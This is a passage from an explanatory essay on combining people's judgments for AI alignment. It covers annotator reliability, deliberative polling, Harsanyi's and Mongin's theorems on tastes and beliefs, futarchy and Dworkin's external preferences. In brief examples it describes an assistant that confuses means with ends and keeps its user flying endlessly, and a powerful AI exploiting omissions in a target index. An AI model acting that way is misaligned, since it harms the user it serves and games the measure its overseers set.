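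To use the tests in training, a developer can multiply each annotator's contribution to the reward model's error by a reliability score:

L = Σₐ Reliabilityₐ · Lₐ

Here Lₐ measures how badly the reward model predicts annotator a's ratings. An annotator with a reliability of 0.2 has a fifth of the influence of one with a reliability of 1. Removing the least consistent annotators altogether, which is the extreme case of this weighting, flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

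The verdicts flipped because consistent annotators were stricter, rating harm about 13 points higher on average than inconsistent annotators did. Filtering out inconsistent annotators therefore reduces noise but also changes the values an AI system learns. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect. An annotator who scores almost every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely give the same prompt two scores 15 points apart, so she will usually pass as consistent however little thought she gives to each one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting produces a better reward model.

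The study doesn't compare questions about annotators' own lives with questions about distant matters, so it can't show that one kind deserves more weight. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, as they can in reports of mood. A resident who always says that the road scheme will shorten her commute passes all the tests even if the scheme lengthens it. The tests also don't detect when annotators understand the task differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while rating different things.

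### Discount people or inform them

If the trouble with distant answers is lack of information, giving them less weight is only one remedy. Another is to find out what people would think if they knew more. An invented poll on the road scheme shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that some residents know the basic facts about the scheme and others don't:

| | Share of town | Share who know the facts | Support among those who don't | Support among those who do |
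|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 60% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Homeowners | 40% | 60% | 50% | 45% |

Counting everyone as they are, the scheme has 46% support. If the town ignores everyone who doesn't know the facts, support rises to 53%, but renters now make up only a third of the people counted. If the town instead assumes that uninformed renters would come to think like informed renters, and uninformed homeowners like informed homeowners, support is

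0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%

and renters keep their 60% share.

The political scientist Scott Althaus used this last method on American opinion surveys, most fully in his 2003 book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. He estimated an equation of roughly this form:

support = a + b·K + c·D + d·(K × D)

K is a person's score on a test of political knowledge, and D stands for characteristics such as income, sex, race and party. The last term allows knowledge to shift different groups' opinions in different directions, as it does with the renters and homeowners. Althaus then set K to its maximum for everyone, left D unchanged and averaged the predictions. Simulated opinion differed from surveyed opinion on many questions, sometimes enough to reverse the majority. Simulated opinion tended to be more liberal on social issues such as abortion and less favorable to expanding the federal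 government.

The main weakness of these simulations is that nobody in them learns anything. People who follow politics may differ from those who don't in ways the survey didn't record, so the uninformed renters might not come to agree with the informed ones if they learned more. A test of who holds which office may also miss knowledge of the facts that bear on a particular policy. An AI system that acted on simulated opinion would be attributing views to people that they have never expressed and might reject.

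Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, surveys people before and after they learn about and discuss an issue. Organizers give a random sample of people balanced briefing materials, then bring them together to talk in moderated small groups and question experts who disagree. In a series of these polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% on average. In 2019, about 520 American voters attended a deliberative poll called America in One Room over a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% to 40%. Views changed much less in a comparison group that did not attend.

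Shifts this large suggest that people held many of their first answers loosely. They don't show that the second answers are right, and it is hard to tell how much of the change came from new facts rather than from meeting people on the other side or wanting to agree with the group. Weekend conferences are also expensive, and developers could hardly hold one for every disputed rating.

Smaller versions are possible. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to write instructions for how an AI assistant should answer a controversial or risky request, first after comparing four sample answers and again after exploring a map of the decisions that lead to different answers. The map included what each answer assumes and what would change under different assumptions. Participants said it helped them see those decisions. The study had only 15 participants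 across three subjects, one of which was annotation, so it shows that informing annotators first is feasible but not that it improves their judgments. Any such tool also gives its designer influence over people's answers, especially when an AI system provides the information.

Informing people seems the better default when a question is important and someone can supply the facts fairly. Giving an answer less weight makes more sense when the person had no stake in it, as with the score for "Hello".

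### Who goes unheard

Discounting uninformed answers would affect some people more than others. Converse found that organized political beliefs were more common in the upper social strata, and in the United States richer, older and more educated people generally score higher on tests of political knowledge. In the invented town, the rule cut renters from a majority to a third, even though it was not based on housing.

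Offering a "don't know" option can have a similar effect. Smith notes that some people choose it out of shyness or lack of confidence. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argued in *Silent Voices* (2004) that Americans who would benefit from more generous welfare policies were more likely to give no answer about them, so the recorded answers understated support. The political scientist John Zaller later came to think that his influential account of how elites shape opinion gave too little weight to opinions that citizens may be unable to put into words when a pollster asks.

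Other evidence makes the pattern less predictable. Sturgis and Smith found that Britons who said they were interested in politics were more likely to offer opinions on invented issues, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to. A filter aimed at pseudo-opinions would therefore remove some people who profess an interest in politics, as well as the poor and the shy. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits and political views explained little or none of the differences in annotators' consistency. Removing inconsistent annotators might then leave the demographic mix much the same, though it would still remove many of the more permissive raters. Developers can check for both effects by comparing the annotators and their ratings before and after filtering. They can restore a group's original share by giving its remaining members more weight, but this works only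 if those members think like the ones who were removed.

People need no political knowledge to report on their own lives, which partly answers the objection to the proposal. A renter who has no view on housing policy can say that her apartment is cold and that the rent takes half her pay. A system that used such reports could give her more influence than an opinion poll does. But somebody would still have to work out which policy would warm the apartment, and if she can't judge the answer, she has to trust whoever does.

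## Combining people's judgments once tastes and beliefs are separated

To act on the renter's report that her apartment is cold, an AI system has to combine that report with a forecast of which policy would warm the apartment and with the reports of neighbors who want other things. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and the difficulties they found come mostly from combining tastes and beliefs in one step.

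### Harsanyi's theorem and the assumption behind it

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members all rank gambles by expected utility. He assumed that society ranks them by expected utility too, and that it follows any preference its members share unanimously, a requirement called the Pareto principle. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

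U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Unanimity produces such a specific formula because it applies to gambles as well as sure outcomes. If each person's expected utility is the same under two gambles, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Its ranking can therefore depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of their values, both to each person and to society. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities ensures that averaging each person's utility also averages society's.

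The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a person with the same chance of being anyone would want everyone to count equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that alignment researchers have used the theorem to argue that an AI serving many people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the theorem requires everyone to hold the same beliefs.

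That requirement suits lotteries with published odds, but a road scheme has no such odds. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved that Harsanyi's result no longer holds when people's probabilities differ. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) explains the proof informally. If both tastes and beliefs vary enough, a society that follows every unanimous preference must take its probabilities or its utilities from a single member, who becomes a kind of dictator. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which also covers indifference, no consistent social ranking exists.

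### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what goes wrong with an example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, each expects

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10

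This is better than zero, so both want to fight, and the Pareto principle requires society to prefer the duel as well.

But the two men cannot both have an 85% chance of winning. If the first man's true chance is p, the sum of their expected utilities is

[p − 5(1 − p)] + [(1 − p) − 5p] = −4

whatever p is. A society that adopted the first man's 85% could favor the duel only by counting his utility more than 41 times as heavily as his opponent's. That is close to letting him decide alone, and it gives some idea of how Mongin's theorem ends in dictatorship.

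Mongin calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*. The men disagree about which outcome is better and about which is likelier, and the disagreements cancel out. In his own example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. One group expects foreign goods and ideas to end the old way of life and is glad of it. The other treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin argues that an international organization should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. He also shows that whenever two people hold different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many options on which they would agree for opposite reasons.

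The same thing can happen in AI training. Suppose two annotators prefer the same frank answer about a drug, one because she hopes and expects it will discourage readers from taking it, the other because he hopes and expects it will encourage them. The reward model receives two votes for the same answer and no sign that the annotators want opposite things.

A false belief can cause trouble even when tastes don't conflict. In a 2001 draft of the duel paper, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler imagine Mary, who loves coffee and picks the cup she thinks contains it. Everyone else is convinced that the cup contains tea, but they don't care which cup she drinks. Applied formally, the Pareto principle would have society prefer the cup she picked, since she wants it and nobody objects. The draft points out that in questions of social welfare only probabilities can be correct or incorrect. By that standard,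 Mary may well be wrong about what the cup contains, but not about liking coffee.

### An equal say over tastes, an unequal say over facts

Gilboa and his coauthors' solution is to follow unanimous judgments only where beliefs agree. Under their *restricted Pareto condition*, society must be indifferent between two options if everyone is indifferent between them and everyone assigns the same probabilities to their outcomes. They prove that this holds if and only if

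u₀ = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ and p₀ = Σᵢ bᵢpᵢ, with Σᵢ bᵢ = 1

Here u₀ and p₀ are society's utility and probabilities, and uᵢ and pᵢ are person i's. The formula for beliefs is surprising because the condition applies only to choices on which people's beliefs already agree.

The proof does not tie a person's weight on tastes, aᵢ, to the same person's weight on beliefs, bᵢ. It hardly restricts the weights at all, and ruling out negative ones requires further conditions. Under most of the conditions in Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), each person gets two positive weights that may differ, one for beliefs and one for utilities. All the weights become equal only when he adds anonymity, which means treating everyone symmetrically.

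People can therefore have an equal say over what matters and an unequal say over what will happen. Take three drivers who all value a shorter commute at +10 and a longer one at −5. Two of them give the road scheme an 80% chance of shortening their commutes. The third is a traffic engineer and gives it 20%. With equal weights on beliefs, the group's probability is 60%, and the scheme is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4

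to each driver. If the engineer's forecast gets 80% of the weight and the others get 10% each, the probability falls to 32%, and the scheme is worth

0.32 × 10 − 0.68 × 5 = −0.2

The engineer's commute counts no more than anyone else's in either calculation. An outside forecaster, such as an AI system, could join the group with zero weight on tastes. In the extreme case, that forecaster gets all the weight on beliefs. This is Division, the version of the proposal that takes evaluations from people and facts from the best predictor.

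The weights on tastes still depend on whether one person's units of utility match another's. Brandl addresses this by rescaling everyone's utility so that their worst possible outcome is 0 and their best is 1. This stops people from gaining influence by using large numbers, but it assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for everyone. The vignettes and pain ratings that psychologists use to compare people's scales were meant to test such assumptions.

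### When people agree on the odds and are wrong

The restricted Pareto condition relies on people's agreement about probabilities, but they may agree only because each knows a different part of the truth. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) gives an abstract example of this problem, which Mongin and Pivato had earlier named *complementary ignorance*.

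A patient has one of four diseases, A, B, C or D. One drug cures A, B and C, and another cures only D. Three doctors each run a different test and keep the result to themselves. The first doctor's test leaves only A or D, the second's leaves B or D, and the third's leaves C or D. Each doctor thinks D has a one in four chance, so they all give the first drug a three in four chance of working. The restricted Pareto condition therefore requires the group to prefer the first drug. But D is the only disease that fits all three tests, so the first drug is certain to fail.

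Mongin gives a simpler example in which two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. An observer who sees neither ball asks both people how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the other ball would have to be white too, and someone who drew a black one will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, any average of their answers is 10%. But the observer can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

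The two people would reach the same conclusion if they heard each other's answers. An AI system should therefore ask people what they base their forecasts on, and let them respond to one another, before it averages the forecasts.

According to Pivato and Tchouante, the philosopher Franz Dietrich proved a similar theorem in 2021 in which society takes a weighted geometric average of people's probabilities. It raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to one. This solves the doctors' problem, because A, B and C each get a zero from two doctors, which leaves only D. But it also means that anyone who is wrongly certain that something is impossible can veto it for the whole group.

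Pivato and Tchouante object to getting the rule for beliefs from the same theorem as the rule for tastes. They argue that choosing collective beliefs is a problem about knowledge, while choosing a social welfare function is a problem of ethics, so there is no reason to expect one theorem to solve both. They apply the Pareto principle only to choices that depend on something like a roulette wheel. Two gamblers may disagree about how hard the croupier will spin it, but the red and black pockets alternate so finely that both give red almost the same chance. Private information about the world hardly changes those odds, so complementary ignorance is much less likely to arise. Pivato and Tchouante recover Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities from these choices alone, without restricting society's beliefs. A separate principle governs beliefs, and someone can accept either principle without the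 other. This is the strongest theoretical support for treating tastes and beliefs separately, since it allows a group to settle how much each person's life counts before deciding whose forecasts to trust.

Another repair allows more differences in belief. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept a unanimous preference if everyone could hold the same belief and still have that preference. In one of their examples, Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and Barry, an investor, gives it 30%. He puts in $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on 30%, so it passes. Ann and Bill's bet on next year's oil price fails, as does the duel, because no shared belief would make both people want it. The test doesn't require anyone to find out what people believe, which would suit an AI system that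 arranges deals between strangers. But it can only approve or reject options that everyone already prefers, and people disagree about most public decisions.

Many people have only a rough range of probabilities in mind. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found that spurious agreement can then arise even if everyone has the same range. For example, Ann and Bob both think that the chance of state A is between 20% and 80%, and that otherwise state B will occur. A reform would give Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and would give Bob the reverse. Ann would expect to gain 10 if the chance of A were 80%, and Bob would expect to gain 10 if it were 20%, so neither is willing to say that the present policy is at least as good as the reform. If society had to share their hesitation, it could not prefer the present policy either, even though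 the reform would leave them 40 worse off in total in either state.

Kurata and Nakamura require society to respect shared hesitation only where people's tastes agree. Suppose a reform would give Ann and Bob 30 each in state A and −70 each in state B, so it is worthwhile only if A has at least a 70% chance. Ann puts that chance at 60% to 80% and Bob at 20% to 30%, so neither is ready to endorse the reform. A planner who adopted Ann's 80% as the official forecast would endorse it anyway. Their rule prevents this by requiring society to keep a range of forecasts that reflects every combination of the probabilities its members find plausible. Similarly, an AI system should treat "I'm not sure" as information about people's beliefs and widen its own range of forecasts.

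### Reliability weights and shared bias

None of these theorems determines how much more the traffic engineer should count than the other drivers. That depends on how accurate each person is. Suppose two people estimate how many minutes the road will save, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. The first person's errors have variance v₁ and the second's v₂. If the first estimate gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the combined estimate has an error variance of

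w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂

This is smallest when 2wv₁ = 2(1 − w)v₂, which gives

w = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂) = (1/v₁) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

This justifies weighting each estimate in the earlier forecast about a new job in proportion to one over its error variance. With variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8. Equal weights would give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first person's estimate alone.

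The rule fails if people make the same mistake. Suppose that n people's estimates are all too high by b on average, perhaps because they read the same leaflet, and that each person also makes independent errors with variance σ². Averaging reduces the independent errors but leaves b as it was, so the mean squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

If b is 3 minutes and σ is 10, more respondents soon stop helping:

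| Number of people | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 109 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.01 |

A single forecaster with no bias and a typical error of 2 minutes has a mean squared error of 4, which beats ten thousand residents. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of language models that learned from much the same text. To allow for shared error, Samuelson and his coauthors let the common belief in their test lie outside the range of everyone's actual beliefs. They write that once we admit each person may be wrong, it is hard to rule out that everyone is.

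Asking people the same question twice helps to estimate σ² but not b. Estimating b requires comparing forecasts with what later happened, which is possible for commute times but very hard for the effects of a constitution. Recruiting people with different sources of information also helps, because their biases are less likely to be in the same direction.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that the usual election rule of giving every ballot the same weight may not carry over to AI training, where some evaluators are more experienced and others are influenced by one another. Differences in reliability are a good reason to give some people's beliefs more weight than others', but not to do the same with judgments about their own lives. A patient whose pain ratings fluctuate can suffer as much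 as one whose ratings are steady, and the remedy is to ask her more often. Ghafouri and colleagues don't make this distinction in the reliability scores they propose for annotators, which apply equally to ratings about facts and ratings about values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a case in which weight on people's tastes is easily confused with weight on their beliefs. Developers might give extra influence to the people whom an AI system's harmful output would hurt most, either because their interests deserve priority or because they know more about the harm. The first reason supports giving their tastes more weight, and the second supports giving their beliefs more weight. If only the second reason applies, developers who got better information elsewhere would have no reason to give these people extra influence.

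Even after tastes and beliefs are separated, people can gain by exaggerating their tastes. A resident who can't influence the traffic forecast can still claim that a longer drive would be unbearable. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. By reporting 0, she lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median would stay at 6, so she would gain nothing if the system used that instead. But the median ignores how strongly people feel, so a resident who would lose her home would count no more than one who mildly dislikes noise.

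### Inferring tastes from mistaken choices

All of this assumes that people's tastes have already been separated from their beliefs. The simplest method is to ask people separately how likely an outcome is and how good it would be. Often, though, an AI system has only people's choices to learn from.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, made an early attempt to infer tastes and mistakes together. In their simulation, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. She takes a long way round to the Vegetarian Cafe. If she knows the area, she is probably avoiding a donut store that would tempt her on the direct route. But if the Noodle Shop is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing it. The program considers many combinations θ of tastes, beliefs and self-control, and scores each one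 by

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

The first term on the right measures how well a combination explains the walk, and the second measures how plausible the combination was beforehand. In another case, a person went to a donut store twice and to the cafe once. The program gave a 59% chance that he preferred the cafe and had given in to temptation, whereas a model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues showed walks like these to 120 people, who also rated temptation as the best explanation. But the program could consider only the kinds of mistake the researchers had built into it.

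Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, bring the idea closer to RLHF, in which people often compare short clips of behavior. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking a single step to the left, and the other shows it making progress in two steps by another route. She prefers the first clip because she wrongly believes that the left edge of the map connects to the right edge, where the treasure is. A learner that assumes she knows the map may conclude that she values being on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip of length T as

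Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

The first part adds up r, which is how good each step is in itself. The second part, V, is how well she expects things to go after the clip ends, so her mistake about the map affects V and not r. They prove that r then ranks possible futures as she would, even if V is wrong. The proof assumes that a reward function can describe her goals and that her choices between clips follow from a single consistent picture of what comes next.

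A learner that confuses tastes with beliefs can do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables only for her health. The paper proves that in some settings even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst possible result.

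Their model has three states, which a story about travel can illustrate. A woman loves visiting her sister abroad (+100 a day) and dislikes the flight (−1). Each visit lasts a day, the flight takes a day, and she then spends about 100 days at home (0) before she can afford to go again. The best plan gives her an average of

(100 − 1) / 102 ≈ 0.97 per day

Suppose her assistant notices how often she books flights and assigns flying a value of 5. It then calculates that the sensible plan is worth (100 + 5) / 102, or about 1.03 a day, while staying on planes forever is worth 5 a day. So it keeps her flying, although she actually gets −1 a day.

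The danger is greatest when the end is rarely available and the means can be repeated without limit. It would be much smaller if nobody could fly twice in a row. Marklund and colleagues also show that a standard method of learning from comparisons can confuse means with ends completely. If people take the future into account when they compare single steps, the method learns V and treats it as r.

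People giving feedback on an AI system may also misjudge what it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* recounts an experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball, though sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper's remedy in this case is to treat the approval as approval of grasping, and the paper works out when this approach is enough to identify what people value. If evaluators always believe that two features occur together, the learner cannot tell from their approval which one they like. It needs examples in which they believe one is present without the other. Developers can also correct the evaluators instead of the learner. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports synthetic experiments in which feedback often led to worse results when evaluators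 assumed that the agent would behave optimally, which gives developers a reason to tell evaluators what the agent can actually do.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

Inference from behavior has a limit that better data cannot remove. In the formula for noisy choice introduced at the start, the probability of choosing an option depends on β · U, where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. But

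β · U = (−β) · (−U)

A woman who likes coffee and usually chooses what she likes behaves exactly like a woman who hates coffee and usually chooses what she hates. The second explanation of her choices is absurd, but observing more of them cannot rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a learner can't identify people's preferences just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain the result, a preference for simple models cannot separate sensible accounts of a person from implausible ones that fit the same behavior, such as the account that people act against their own preferences. This doesn't contradict Marklund and Van Roy's theorem, because they assume a particular way in which goals and beliefs produce choices. Without that assumption, a learner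 could not rely on the theorem to recover people's goals.

So the learner has to bring some assumptions of its own, and people's judgments about their own lives are a promising source of them. If the woman says that she enjoys her coffee, the absurd explanation can be true only if she is misreporting her feelings as well as choosing badly. Her statement is also behavior, so the learner must assume that people usually mean what they say about how they feel. This modest assumption has some support from evidence that other people's estimates of a patient's pain match the patient's own. It is much safer than assuming that people know what a new road will do to traffic.

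### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system of government, called *futarchy*, based on a similar separation. Citizens would express their values by electing representatives, who would define a measure of how well the country is doing. Betting markets would then use people's beliefs to predict which policies would raise that measure.

In the town with the road scheme, residents might vote to judge success after three years by an index from 0 to 100 that covers commuting times, noise and child safety. Traders could then use two markets to buy contracts that pay a dollar for each point on the index. Trades in the first market would count only if the town built the road, and trades in the second only if it didn't. Trades in the other market would be refunded. If contracts cost $62 in the first market and $57 in the second, the town would build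 the road. Anyone who knew the price was wrong could make money by correcting it. Residents would have equal votes on the index, while influence over the forecast would shift toward people who had been right before, without a committee choosing the experts.

Each trade resembles Ann and Bill's bet on the oil price, which both want only because at least one of them is mistaken. The purpose of trading in Hanson's plan is to give everyone else a price, so a trade doesn't have to benefit both traders.

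A price of this kind can be misleading. If the council tends to build roads only when the local economy is booming, the index will probably be higher when it builds, even if the road makes no difference. Traders who understand this will pay more for the first contract, and the town will wrongly conclude that the road raises the index. A small market may also attract too few informed traders, and a contractor who wants the work can afford to lose some money pushing up the price.

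The index is at least as hard to get right as the forecast. Anything the residents leave out of it won't affect the decision, and a powerful AI system told to raise the index would find the omissions faster than a council would. It would be safer for people to make the decision themselves and use the markets to inform it. Developers could also reward accuracy, as the plan does, by scoring human and AI forecasters on their past predictions and giving more weight to the beliefs of those who score well.

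### Who gets to correct the beliefs

Someone has to decide which answers contain false beliefs and how to correct them. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers could abuse such corrections to "intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". They also ask whether the true values that a correction is supposed to uncover correspond to anything real.

The road scheme shows how much power the official forecast gives to whoever controls it. A council with that control could count the resident as a supporter or an opponent by setting the forecast chance of a shorter commute above or below one in three. It could still truthfully claim to have respected all of her tastes.

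The council could also abuse the line between taste and belief. If residents say that the road will ruin the neighborhood, the council could treat this as a forecast about noise, measure the noise and dismiss the complaint. But the residents may have meant that they don't want to live beside a highway, however quiet it is. Likewise, a company could classify users' complaints that its chatbot manipulates them as a misunderstanding of how the chatbot works.

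But leaving beliefs uncorrected doesn't remove this kind of power. If a developer's leaflet persuaded the town that the road would halve everyone's commute, counting the residents' answers uncorrected would favor the developer. A better response is to make corrections visible and open to challenge. The system should keep the original answers and publish the result both with and without the correction. It should correct only checkable claims, using forecasts from people or systems with a public record and no stake in the outcome. When a correction reverses someone's answer, the system should show her the new forecast and ask whether she has changed her mind. If she still objects, the system has probably misread a value as a belief, or she has a reason to distrust the forecast.

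These precautions work better for a town than for a language model with millions of users. Developers can't follow up with every annotator about every rating, so they would have to check samples and let outsiders audit the rest.

### Negotiating rules instead of adding up preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against making combined preferences the target for AI. Some of their objections apply even if beliefs are perfectly separated from tastes. They argue that people may have no common scale on which to compare their lives, and that optimizing everyone's preferences together would take an impossible amount of computation. They also argue that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial, and that a single system with that much power would be dangerous even if it were impartial. They instead propose negotiated standards for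 each kind of AI system, such as the rules of the road for self-driving cars.

The standards would not have to follow the majority. In their example of a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, copyright holders could get a veto. A weighted sum of utilities would rule out the stories only if the holders' losses, or the wider harm from ignoring their rights, outweighed the users' enjoyment.

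They also propose that when people can't agree, each group can use its own AI system if that system has little effect on outsiders. Where a system could do serious harm, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards, and they expect people to agree on rules more easily than on how to weigh everyone's preferences. Both outcomes are plausible but uncertain. People with little bargaining power may accept a bad rule because having no agreement would be worse for them, whereas a weighted sum of preferences at least counts their losses.

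Negotiation also handles complementary ignorance better than averaging does. The three doctors would quickly find the right drug if they had to justify their choice to one another. Negotiation offers less protection against spurious unanimity. Drivers and parents might both accept a rule that lets a traffic-control AI reroute cars past the school, the drivers because they expect it to happen every day and the parents because they expect it to happen once a year. They would discover the disagreement after the rule took effect, unless someone had asked both groups how often they expected the rerouting to happen.

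Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could often follow the rules that people *would* agree on, because real negotiations are slow and expensive. To work out what the drivers and parents would agree on, a system needs to know how much each group minds delay and danger, and must decide how often the imagined negotiators expect cars to pass the school.

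## Preferences about other people's lives

The resident may keep worrying about the schoolchildren however much she learns about the road, so correcting her traffic forecast doesn't settle what an AI system should do about that worry. Restriction counts only preferences about a person's own life, so it would exclude her worry.

The reason for discarding preferences about other people's lives comes from the unkind ones, though discarding kind ones seems perverse. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a prejudiced majority that finds it very disagreeable even to know that a small minority lives among them. If society adds up everyone's satisfaction, driving the minority out may produce the highest total. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare replied that no real bigots have desires strong enough to outweigh their victims'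 suffering. But Chang points out that the desires needn't be strong if there are enough bigots, and that they could also change the outcome of ordinary decisions about immigration or discrimination.

### Counting some people twice

In 1977 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving out external preferences such as these and counting only personal ones. BLTC Research's *Preference* defines personal preferences as those about what a person does or gets themselves.

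Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is double counting. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 will do neither but admire athletes and would like them to have a pool. The theater wins by 50 to 40 on personal preferences, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 if the town also counts external preferences. The 40 swimmers then have the influence of 60 people, and the theatergoers lose because they have no outside supporters.

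The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring the 20 admirers would be undercounting, since they want something too. Each of the 110 residents has only one vote. Chang agrees that counting the admirers' preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later wrote that he had used the phrase "double counting" to summarize his argument, not to make it.

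Dworkin's underlying argument is that utilitarians cannot consistently help to fulfill a theory they must regard as false. Suppose a Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied than Jews, just because of who they are. Utilitarians must reject the Nazi's theory because they think everyone's preferences deserve equal weight. Chang sees no strict contradiction, because a utilitarian can reject a view and still count it among the things people want. But he thinks this would turn the utilitarian into a kind of pollster, who carries out baseless views because they are popular and makes other people bear the consequences. Dworkin's argument would also exclude preferences based on any other moral or political theory that competes with utilitarianism, including egalitarian ones such as John Rawls's theory of justice.

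John Harsanyi, the economist behind the weighted sum of utilities, wanted to exclude fewer preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he left out antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of general goodwill, which gives them no reason to help anyone hurt others. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but their hostile preferences don't count.

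Harsanyi counted the extra weight that people give to family and friends, but favoritism can do much the same damage as malice. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when Black people succeed but more pleased when white people do. If a law school counted the preferences of enough people like him, white applicants would have an advantage even though nobody wished Black applicants harm.

### Ninety people against ten

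Suppose that 10 people in a community of 100 hold a weekly ritual in a private house. It is central to their lives and worth 8 to each of them. The other 90 never see or hear it but mildly dislike the idea, at −1 each. Counting all preferences gives

10 × 8 − 90 × 1 = −10

so the community should ban the ritual. Without external preferences the total is +80, and the ritual should continue. A majority vote would ban it by 90 to 10 however much it meant to the ten.

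Giving the dislike less weight protects the ten only if few people dislike the ritual. If the dislike counts for a tenth of its original weight, the total is 80 − 9 = +71. But in a city where 900 people dislike the ritual, the total is 80 − 90 = −10 again. Chang would therefore exclude external preferences completely instead of discounting them.

Counting only personal preferences doesn't always favor the minority. If drumming at the ritual keeps 30 neighbors awake and each loses 3, the total is 80 − 90 = −10, and the ten would have to drum more quietly or meet elsewhere.

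The case is harder if the 90 feel upset whenever they think about the ritual. "It upsets me" is a sincere judgment about one's own life, and a system that asked people how they felt would record it as experienced utility. So asking people only about themselves doesn't keep external preferences out. The system would also have to find out what each feeling is about. Williams suggested that utilitarians should ignore discomfort that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

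Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?* proposed a right to moral independence, which would also exclude this kind of distress. Under this right, people should not lose liberties or opportunities just because others think their way of life ignoble or wrong, even if that thought causes those others real pain. A government could still ban pornography if it caused violent crime, for example.

Dworkin then asked whether a town could restrict pornographic posters for reasons of taste alone. Someone might dislike passing them on the way to the grocer, just as they might like pink sunsets but not pink houses. Dworkin doubted that real motives are so simple. Some people detest themselves for looking, others resent what their neighbors are getting away with, and parents' hopes for what their children will think about sex are themselves moral opinions. He concluded that we don't know what would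 remain of people's objections without the moral condemnation. When an annotator marks an AI's response as offensive, a developer would have the same difficulty separating taste from moral condemnation.

### The stranger on the train

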